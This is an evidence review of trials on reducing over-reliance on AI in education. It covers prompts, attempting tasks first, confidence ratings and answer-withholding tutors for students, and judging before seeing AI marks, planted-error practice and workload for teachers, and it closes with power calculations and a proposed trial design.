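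Buçinca and colleagues measured the decisions people made with AI help and never tested them without it. Their experiment therefore shows that forcing people to think can make them less likely to accept wrong AI answers, but not that they learn more. Students need to learn the material too, because a student who rejects a wrong answer about photosynthesis may still be unable to explain photosynthesis later.

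### Six trials that steered students

More direct evidence comes from trials that give every student the same AI but steer some of them to use it differently. Contractor and Reyes identified six such trials. The table shows how much the steering improved unaided scores, compared with using the AI without steering.

| How researchers steered students | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| A structured sequence of prompts, in engineering | 0.78 higher |
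| Written guidance | 0.22 higher |
| Hints instead of answers, in the Turkish maths trial | 0.18 higher |
| Compulsory note-taking, in reading comprehension | 0.13 to 0.14 higher |
| Written guidance, in language learning | No gain |
| A programming tutor with built-in support | No clear difference |

Steering led to better results than unsteered AI in four of six trials, which is encouraging, but unsteered AI can be a low standard to beat. Four of the six trials also had a group with no AI, and steered students clearly learned more than that group only in the engineering trial. In the other three, they scored between 0.01 and 0.12 standard deviations lower, differences small enough to be due to chance. Steering may therefore often only prevent harm that the AI would otherwise cause.

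### Attempting the task first

A student who tries a problem before seeing any AI output has to recall what she knows and finds out where she gets stuck. She also has her own answer to compare with the AI's. Without it, she may mistake following a clear solution for being able to produce one.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected a delay of this sort to help. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test, and paid them a small amount for each right answer. One group had only the text, another had an AI tutor from the start, and a third had to read for ten minutes before the tutor appeared.

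The result was the opposite of what they predicted. On the unaided test, students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had only the text. Students who had to read first scored 0.13 higher than the text-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two AI groups was only marginally significant. Students who had waited tended to send a burst of long messages as soon as the tutor appeared, while the others gradually integrated it into their reading.

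This counts against the idea that delay is useful in itself. It is weaker evidence against having students attempt a problem first, because the students who waited only had to read. They couldn't take notes and didn't have to commit to an answer. They also had 15 minutes with the tutor, compared with 25 for the others.

Chen offers weak evidence for having students attempt work before AI helps them. Students with less confidence in their own ability used the chatbot more, and this partly explained their lower midterm scores. But they also made more use of a separate tool that reviewed proofs, which was associated with higher final exam scores. Students presumably had to write a proof before the review tool could help. However, students chose how much to use each tool, so the tools may not have caused the differences in scores.

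A teacher who wants to try this should ask for something specific, such as a first line of working or a one-sentence answer, because many students will type "don't know" if that is enough to unlock the chatbot.

### Prompts to explain or judge an answer

Reflection prompts are meant to make students think about an AI's answer instead of just reading it. A student who has to explain why an answer is right may notice a step she can't justify. If she has to judge the answer, she needs a standard, such as the definition in her textbook or a rough estimate of the result.

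The engineering trial in the table, by Hou and colleagues, has the most impressive result for any kind of prompt. The researchers randomly assigned 95 undergraduates to review construction material with AI and a structured prompting framework, with AI alone, or with lecture slides. AI alone was hardly better than the slides. The framework structured what students asked the AI, which isn't quite the same as making them explain things themselves, and the trial was small.

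Written advice is easier to provide but less reliable. In the language trial, Franco and colleagues had 572 students at the University of Nottingham study Esperanto, some with brief guidance on using ChatGPT to learn. Fewer of the students given guidance pasted the questions straight into the chatbot, but the guidance didn't raise their exam scores. Schools that judge a lesson on AI use by whether students behave better afterwards could therefore count it as a success even if scores don't improve.

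More mental effort isn't always more useful. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the missing parts. In two studies with 264 and 210 people, partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, so the result may not carry over to learning. It is still a reason to test reflection prompts against plain explanations before building a course around the prompts.

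### Confidence ratings

A student can rate how confident she is in an answer before checking it. This should help her notice when she is certain but wrong, and plan her revision accordingly. The rating can only help if she then finds out whether she was right, because feeling that she has learned something is a poor guide to whether she has.

In the Turkish trial, students with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Students with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, but they hadn't. A student in either group could have sincerely written "I understand this topic now" and been wrong.

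People can also underrate themselves. At Middlebury, AI raised students' test scores but not their ratings of their own knowledge. A week later, students guessed they had answered about 37 or 38 per cent of the questions correctly, but the average score was 51 per cent.

Neither trial varied whether students rated their confidence, so these results show why a rating can mislead, but not whether making one helps. The safest approach is to combine the rating with a short question that students answer without AI. If a student says she is 90 per cent sure of each of ten answers and gets six right, she learns that she was overconfident as well as how well she knows the topic.

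### Learning journals

In a learning journal, a student records how she used AI, what she understood and what she would do differently. The aim is for her to notice a pattern, such as asking AI for the answer whenever a problem takes more than two minutes, and plan to change it.

The closest evidence in the six trials is for note-taking. Kreijkes and colleagues required some secondary school pupils to take notes while using AI to understand a text, and these pupils later scored slightly higher on unaided tests. Keeping a journal may not produce the same gain, because pupils examine their own habits instead of processing the content of a text.

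*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI mentoring for disadvantaged students that emphasised strategy and reflection and did not allow the AI to supply answers. It suggests that AI used this way can support students' control of their own learning. Because the mentoring combined reflection with a ban on answers, we can't credit any benefit to reflection alone.

Journals also depend on students' honesty and memory. A week after the Middlebury session, 17 per cent of students with access to AI said they had used it to draft text, but their chat logs showed that 29 per cent had. For editing, the figures were 14 per cent and 23 per cent. Some students may have forgotten or understood the question differently, but a teacher who read only their accounts would have underestimated how much of the writing AI did.

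Students may also know what good use looks like without practising it. When Contractor and Reyes asked how AI affects learning, respondents said in 69 per cent of the usable answers that it depends on how students use it. Yet more than a third of those who used AI in the experiment had it do at least some of the work. Students whose journals count towards a grade will probably make many sensible remarks about using AI responsibly, and a chatbot can write those too. If a school uses journals, it should compare a few of them with the chat logs and ask students to explain a piece of work aloud.

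### Lessons on AI's errors

A lesson on AI's errors might show a class a fluent answer with an invented quotation and ask them to find the problem. The lesson should make students trust AI less and give them ways to check its answers, such as substituting a solution back into an equation.

Checking AI answers for errors addresses a different danger from the loss of learning. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI had the right solutions, and people still did worse once they lost access to it. A student who confirms that a chatbot's algebra is correct and then copies it has avoided a wrong answer but hasn't practised algebra. As AI makes fewer mistakes, lessons that present errors as the main reason not to copy will also become less convincing.

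De Simone and colleagues randomly assigned 759 secondary school students in Nigeria either to practise English with an AI chatbot in teacher-guided sessions or to a group without AI. The AI group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on an unaided English test. The programme also taught AI and digital skills, but the effect of those lessons can't be separated from the effects of the chatbot and the teachers' guidance, because the same students received all three.

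### Tutors that withhold answers

A software tutor that gives hints but not answers leaves the last steps to the student. She can't use it to skip the work, even if she doesn't decide to reflect.

The Turkish trial is the best evidence that withholding answers can prevent harm, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the guarded tutor also had correct solutions and advice from teachers, which the plain chatbot lacked. Bassner and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a tutor designed to support learning, using a 90-minute programming exercise at the Technical University of Munich. Among the 275 students analysed, those with either AI did better on the exercise than those without, but neither AI group had learned more, as measured by an unaided test. Because ChatGPT did no clear harm, the study couldn't test whether the specially designed tutor prevents it.

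Hints may help some students much more than others. In the first of two five-week physics trials in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), low-achieving Chinese high school students who got AI-generated hints improved by 0.67 standard deviations. This effect is large but rests on few students, because the trial divided 121 students into three groups and then by achievement. Contractor and Reyes report that, on average across all students, none of the AI versions in the two trials clearly beat ordinary study.

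Other tutors have produced gains over teaching without AI. *When AI performs, what remains* (2026) describes a trial in which 194 physics undergraduates learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active class. In Sierra Leone, classes that used Google's Guided Learning feature for half of their maths lessons scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unaided test after eight weeks. The trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* also had promising results, but a person could edit every message. None of these studies compares a tutor that withholds answers with an otherwise identical one that gives them.

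Practice may matter as much as the hints. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a study led by the economist Philip Oreopoulos in which students had to practise a skill until they showed some mastery of it. When they also had an AI tutor, they scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later than students with conventional computerised teaching. Adding the AI tutor without the repeated practice was not enough.

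### Reflection that students choose

Many studies report that students who use AI thoughtfully learn more than those who ask it for answers, but thoughtful students probably learn more anyway.

The fractions experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. People who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, and people who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. That 11-point gap could reflect differences between the people who chose each approach, rather than the effect of asking for hints. People who had the AI but never used it solved 89 per cent, while the control group, who had no AI, solved 77 per cent. Both groups worked without AI, so the 12-point gap between them must largely reflect differences between the people. The groups had done about equally well on a short test beforehand, so similar scores on that test didn't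 rule out such differences.

At Middlebury, students who used AI to explain things kept an advantage a week later, while those who got it to do the work did not. This fits the theory well, but the second group had only seven students. The 20 who mixed the two uses did at least as well on the tests as the 46 who used AI only for explanations, which fits the theory less well. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) followed 95 school students who talked freely with an AI. It can predict their scores from how they sought help, but it can't show what would happen if a teacher changed the way they sought it.

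Building reflection into the tool avoids this problem because researchers can assign it at random. It also reaches students who would never choose to reflect. The second physics trial in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* came close to comparing the two approaches. Some of its 266 students chose the type of AI help they received, while the system chose for others. Neither group clearly scored higher on the exam than students who had received no AI help.

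Students can avoid compulsory reflection by switching to a tool that doesn't require it. An interviewee in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* says that people usually abandon consumer tools that demand mental effort, however much the effort would help them. If a school's AI tutor requires an attempt before it helps, a student can use an ordinary chatbot on her phone instead. Schools can require students to use the tutor in supervised lessons, but for homework they still depend on students wanting to learn.

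An AI tutor may not benefit the students who most need help. In the Berlin experiment, the tutor most helped students who started with little knowledge but procrastinated less and were less drawn to distractions. Students who know little and have poor self-control may need a teacher nearby more than they need a better prompt.

### How much a null result shows

Several of these trials found no clear effect, but they aren't equally informative. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly this many students in each:

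n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average student past about 8 in every 100 classmates. Detecting it takes 400 students in each group (16 ÷ 0.2²). Chen's trial had 148 students in total. If half had the tutor, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations or more, so it can't rule out a worthwhile gain or a worrying loss.

Neither result was significant, but the null result for the guarded tutor in Turkey is much stronger. The tutor's plausible effect on the exam ranged from about 3 marks worse to 2 marks better out of 100, which rules out a large loss or a large gain.

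Large positive results from small trials need the same caution. Hou and colleagues had only about 32 students in each group, so the true benefit of structured prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3 standard deviations. It is probably towards the lower end, because a small trial reaches statistical significance only when its estimate happens to be large.

A teacher who compares two classes of 30 could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.73 standard deviations, which is larger than almost anything these trials found. Detecting smaller effects would require several schools to work together. They could give all their students the same AI tool, randomly choose which students must attempt each problem before using it, and give everyone an unaided test at least a week later. If they randomize whole classes rather than individual students, they will need even more students,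 because classmates share a teacher.

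## Whether reflection and training protect teachers from over-reliance

A teacher who relies too much on an AI marker may approve wrong marks and gradually get worse at marking. Schools and universities often respond to this risk by training staff or asking them to reflect on how they use AI. Whether this works depends on which outcome is measured, because a course can make teachers feel more confident without helping them catch more errors.

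In four recent studies, teachers received training in using AI, or trainee teachers committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Some of the studies measured more than one outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, knowledge and confidence | 3 | Trained teachers learned more about AI than a control group |
| Stated intentions | 1 | Teachers said they were more inclined to scrutinise AI output |
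| Observed overriding of AI | 1 | Trainees who judged first copied wrong advice less often |
| Errors caught | 1 | Trainees who judged first gave more right answers despite wrong advice |
| Marking skill without AI | 0 | None |

The only study that measured errors used advice about teaching decisions, not marks.

### What teachers say after a course

*Fostering AI literacy in education* (Niewint-Gori, Storai and Mori, 2026) compared teachers before and after training, with a control group. The 60 secondary school teachers who took the training gained general knowledge of AI and got better at telling it apart from other software. But a teacher with this knowledge can still approve a wrong mark. *Teacher training in the age of AI* (2026), from the University of Cologne, also examines AI literacy and attitudes.

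*Training for Scrutiny Without Cost to Adoption* (Shenoy, 2026) came closer to measuring oversight. Teachers at two sites in Karnataka, India, used AI in a single session to draft lesson plans, assessment questions and feedback. At one site they also learned to write prompts and verify the output. Their self-reported tendency to scrutinise AI rose by 0.52 standard deviations, and they were no less keen to use it.

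However, Shenoy asked about scrutiny only at the site that taught verification, so this result has no comparison group. The second survey came straight after the session, when teachers knew what the organisers hoped to hear. Shenoy acknowledges that the study measured teachers' disposition, not whether they detected errors.

Teachers can also have sensible rules without any training. In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), one teacher accepted AI marking of multiple-choice questions, but would let AI mark other work only if it had the full rubric. The teacher claimed to stick to this rule even when short of time, though an interview can't show whether that is true.

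In the Greek experiment on wrong marks, teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. Yet Goulas and colleagues found that teachers left more of a harsh error in place when they thought it came from AI. Getting teachers to express more scepticism in surveys may therefore do little for their students.

Attitudes also differed from behaviour in *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), but with a better outcome. In this experiment, 273 trainee teachers revised a maths learning goal after feedback from an expert, a fellow student or an AI. They rated the AI's feedback more highly if they believed a person had written it, but how much of it they used depended on its quality.

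### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

The best evidence on errors comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to make a decision before seeing the AI's advice, to see the advice first, or to work without AI.

The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios. For each one, they chose a teaching plan from four options and a reason for it from another four. A panel of seven experts had reviewed the answers. Half of the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed her work. The wrong advice treated her silence as disengagement and recommended calling on students at random.

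| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan and reason when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the AI's wrong plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right plan and reason when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right plan and reason two weeks later, without AI | 47.2% | 40.8% |

Judging first clearly helped when the advice was wrong. The benefit was similar when Yan included participants who had rushed or failed an attention check. The unaided test is much weaker evidence, because the plausible difference was anywhere from about 2 points worse to 14 points better. The test had only six questions, and trainees who had never seen the AI scored 45.2 per cent on it.

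How much judging first helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. It gained 16.2 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lost 1.0 when it was right. If *p* is the share of advice that is wrong, then:

overall gain = 16.2p − 1.0 × (1 − p)

The gain is zero when *p* is 1.0 ÷ 17.2, or about 6 per cent, so an AI marker that gets 8 per cent of scripts wrong would be just above break-even. But the 1-point loss could easily be due to chance, and the trial can't rule out a considerably larger loss, which would raise the break-even rate. If the AI is very accurate, keeping teachers in practice may be a stronger reason for them to judge first than catching errors.

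The trial also doesn't show that reflective people are better overseers. All the trainees had to commit to an answer, whatever their habits, and nobody taught them to spot AI errors. The trial is therefore better evidence for changing the order in which markers see information than for a course that leaves the order unchanged. Experienced teachers marking real scripts might respond differently from trainees answering multiple-choice questions.

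### Written reasons

A department could go further and require markers to write a reason before accepting an AI mark. Writing might expose a weak judgement, since it is hard to explain why an essay deserves 58 without thinking about it. Yan's trainees only picked a reason from a list, so their results don't show how much writing one would add.

It matters at what point a form asks teachers for their reasons. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the other half and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same.

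A marking screen that lets teachers accept an AI mark with one click but makes them write a paragraph to change it would create the same incentive. It would be better to ask teachers for a short reason for every mark before the AI's mark appears. At a minute each, that would add two hours to a batch of 120 scripts. Someone would also need to check the reasons occasionally, because a tired marker can paste a stock comment such as "sound argument, limited evidence" under almost any essay.

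### Practice with planted errors

Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) proposes that software students repeatedly practise on AI output that is right, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or right for the wrong reason. In marking, an example of the last kind might be an essay that deserves the 58 the AI gave it, but not for the AI's stated reason that it lacks a conclusion, because it has one.

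Seeing errors may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. Beck and colleagues showed half of the workers three wrong figures at the start and the other half three right ones, but this made no clear difference to how well they checked the next seven. However, nobody had told the workers which figures were wrong, so a practice session should reveal the agreed mark after each script and explain it.

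The workers caught 82 per cent of mistyped or invented figures, but only 31 per cent of the errors they couldn't find without understanding the rules for reporting emissions. A marker who can spot a total that doesn't add up may likewise miss a mark given for an irrelevant definition. Practice in applying marking standards might therefore help as much as practice with AI.

Teaching experience seems to help somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the public 76 per cent. People with no AI suggestions were wrong less often on the same questions, so the tutors' expertise didn't stop the AI from misleading them.

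A short warning is easier to give than practice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 university students on a made-up diagnosis task, a warning reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. But the University of Warwick's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* found that a short AI literacy lesson left students' over-reliance much the same and led them to reject more good advice.

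Rejecting good advice matters most when the AI is usually right. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers who disliked AI were more accurate, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which gives suspicious workers an advantage. Suppose an AI marker gets 8 marks in 100 wrong, and training raises the share of these that reviewers catch from 40 to 60 per cent. Reviewers then correct 1.6 more marks per 100. But if the training also raises needless changes from 2 to 5 per cent of the 92 right marks, reviewers spoil about 2.8 more, and students are worse off. Practice batches should therefore contain mostly right marks, and trainers should count both missed errors and needless changes.

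### Moderation meetings and reflective journals

In a moderation meeting, markers compare the marks they gave the same scripts and argue about the reasons. A lecturer who accepted the AI's mark of 58 might have to defend it to a colleague who gave the essay 64. This seems a promising way to catch errors of judgement, but the evidence that it protects against over-reliance on AI is indirect.

Such a meeting can also give false reassurance. Beck and colleagues note that agreement between reviewers may overstate quality when they have all seen the same AI suggestion. If four lecturers see the AI's mark of 58 first and all settle between 57 and 60, they may agree because they saw the AI's mark. They should bring marks they recorded before seeing it, and discuss the AI's mark last.

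A more basic limitation of reflective journals is that a teacher can write only about the wrong marks she noticed, not the ones she missed. She might still notice a useful pattern, such as that she changes the AI's marks less often at the end of the day. As with students' journals, a department should compare some entries with the records.

### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) is often cited for the claim that trusting AI makes people think less. In this survey, 319 people who use AI at work described 936 tasks they had done with it. According to the summary in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), people who were more confident in the AI's ability reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability, or in their ability to evaluate the AI's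 output, reported more.

The survey can't show that confidence in AI caused people to think less, for several reasons:

- The direction could be the reverse. People who rarely check the AI discover few of its errors, so they may become more confident in it.
- The task could explain both answers. Someone who asks AI to reformat a list has good grounds for confidence and little need for critical thinking.
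- People reported their own thinking. A confident user may have checked the output quickly and forgotten about it, while a nervous one remembers every doubt.

A survey of workers provides limited evidence about teachers checking marks. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) describes causal tests of how AI affects critical thinking as ongoing research.

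Beck and colleagues measured the attitudes of about 1,200 of their workers a week before the task, then counted the errors those workers missed. This method doesn't rely on people's memories, but the researchers didn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from other workers in other ways too.

The type of confidence that training builds matters. Shenoy's teachers became about a third of a standard deviation more confident in using AI. If they became more confident in their own ability to evaluate its output, Lee and colleagues' results are encouraging. But the Greek teachers who felt confident with technology were among those who deferred most clearly to harsh AI marks. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) suggests that people with moderate AI knowledge judge it best, while very experienced users may trust it too much. It is therefore hard to tell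 whether a rise in confidence after a course is good news without testing whether teachers catch more errors.

### Do teachers forget how to mark?

The fear that teachers will lose their sense of the marking standards is reasonable, but there seems to be no direct evidence that their unaided marking gets worse after a period of AI marking. A proper test would measure how their unaided marking changed over that period and compare this with the change among teachers who kept marking by hand.

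Medicine offers an analogy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that experienced Polish endoscopists working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of bowel examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a different mix of patients or the season could explain the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill among 13 Norwegian endoscopists after they stopped using AI. Both studies concern spotting something on a screen, which is quite different from weighing an argument.

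Teachers who keep marking could still absorb the AI's faults. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 set of experiments, found that people who had worked with a biased AI later made the same kind of errors without it. If an AI marker rewards long essays, a new lecturer who learns to mark alongside it might come to see length as a sign of quality. Comparing her marks with the AI's would then make her look reliable, because both would share the same bias.

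A randomised trial of AI in teaching is more worrying, though it didn't test marking. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports that students felt less motivated when their teachers had access to an AI teaching assistant. When teachers who were already weaker had access, their students also scored lower in final exams. The lower scores could have come from those teachers using the AI's work uncritically, even if they lost no skill themselves.

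### The case that workload is the real problem

A lecturer may understand automation bias and still click "approve" because she has no time to read. At 250 words a minute, 120 essays of 1,500 words take 12 hours to read. If her department allows four hours, she can read at most 40 of them, however much training she has had on AI. If the department responds to careless checking with a reflection workshop, it may only take up more of her time.

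Some evidence supports this view. In Jisc's pilot, careful oversight was hard to combine with saving time, and Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which time pressure made people anchor more strongly on AI suggestions. In their own experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. The bonus was only 75p, but the result suggests that urging people to try harder isn't enough.

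But workload can't be the whole explanation. The Greek teachers had only one piece of work to grade, and when the grade was too harsh, they still corrected only about half of the error on average. Yan's trainees didn't have many scripts to grade either, yet in the group that saw wrong advice first, nearly half of the answers were complete copies of it.

In practice, it seems a department should first give reviewers enough time to read, then change what they see before they judge, and only then pay for training. Recording a mark before seeing the AI's advice may take little extra time once the marker has read the script. In Yan's trial, the group that saw the advice first took somewhat longer, although it also had an extra prompt to review its answers.

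### A trial that would settle the question

The nearest existing design is *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (2026), a registered trial by the team behind the Greek experiment. It planned to recruit 1,200 teachers, with half starting an eight-week course on AI and half waiting. After five weeks, the trial would randomly split the teachers taking the course into two groups. One group would learn to oversee AI, including how to find errors and bias, and the other would learn about digital tools that don't use AI. All would grade short examples with AI recommendations of varying strictness.

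The trial was due to finish in June 2026, but no results seem to be public yet. It should show whether oversight training changes how teachers respond to AI marks. But its last survey comes at the end of the course, too early to show whether any effect lasts or whether teachers lose skill.

A fuller trial could randomly assign teachers to five groups for one school year:

| Group | Marks with AI | Training | Time for each script |
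|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Planted errors with feedback | Usual |
| B | Yes | Planted errors with feedback | Enough to read everything |
| C | Yes | Other digital tools | Usual |
| D | Yes | Other digital tools | Enough to read everything |
| E | No | Other digital tools | Enough to read everything |

Comparing groups A and B with groups C and D would show the effect of training, and comparing A and C with B and D would show the effect of time. Group E would show how marking skill develops without AI. Everybody would mark the same archived scripts.

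The AI groups would each review 100 scripts over the year, 10 of them with wrong AI marks, some too harsh and some too generous. Researchers would count the errors teachers caught and the correct marks they changed to wrong ones. Six months after the last AI-assisted batch, all five groups would mark 30 new scripts without AI. The researchers would compare those marks with marks agreed by experienced markers who had never seen the AI's marks, and with each teacher's results on a similar test before the trial.

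To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *δ* in the share of errors caught, each side of a comparison needs roughly this many teachers:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ (m × δ²)

Here *p* is the average share of planted errors that teachers catch, *m* is the number of planted errors each teacher sees, and *ρ* measures how similar each teacher's results are across errors. *ρ* is 0 if knowing that a teacher caught one error doesn't help predict whether they will catch the next, and 1 if each teacher catches all of them or none. With *p* at 0.45, *m* at 10 and *ρ* at 0.2, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 110 teachers in each group.

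The skill test needs more teachers, about 180 in each group or 900 in total, to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between group E and one of the AI groups. If one in five dropped out before the final test, researchers would need to recruit 1,125, slightly fewer than the registered trial planned.

With 180 teachers in each group, the trial could also detect whether training raises the share of errors teachers catch by 11 percentage points more when they have enough time than when they don't. If training helped only teachers with enough time, a department would have to pay for both training and marking hours. If groups B and D did equally well and both beat A and C, the department should spend its training budget on marking hours.
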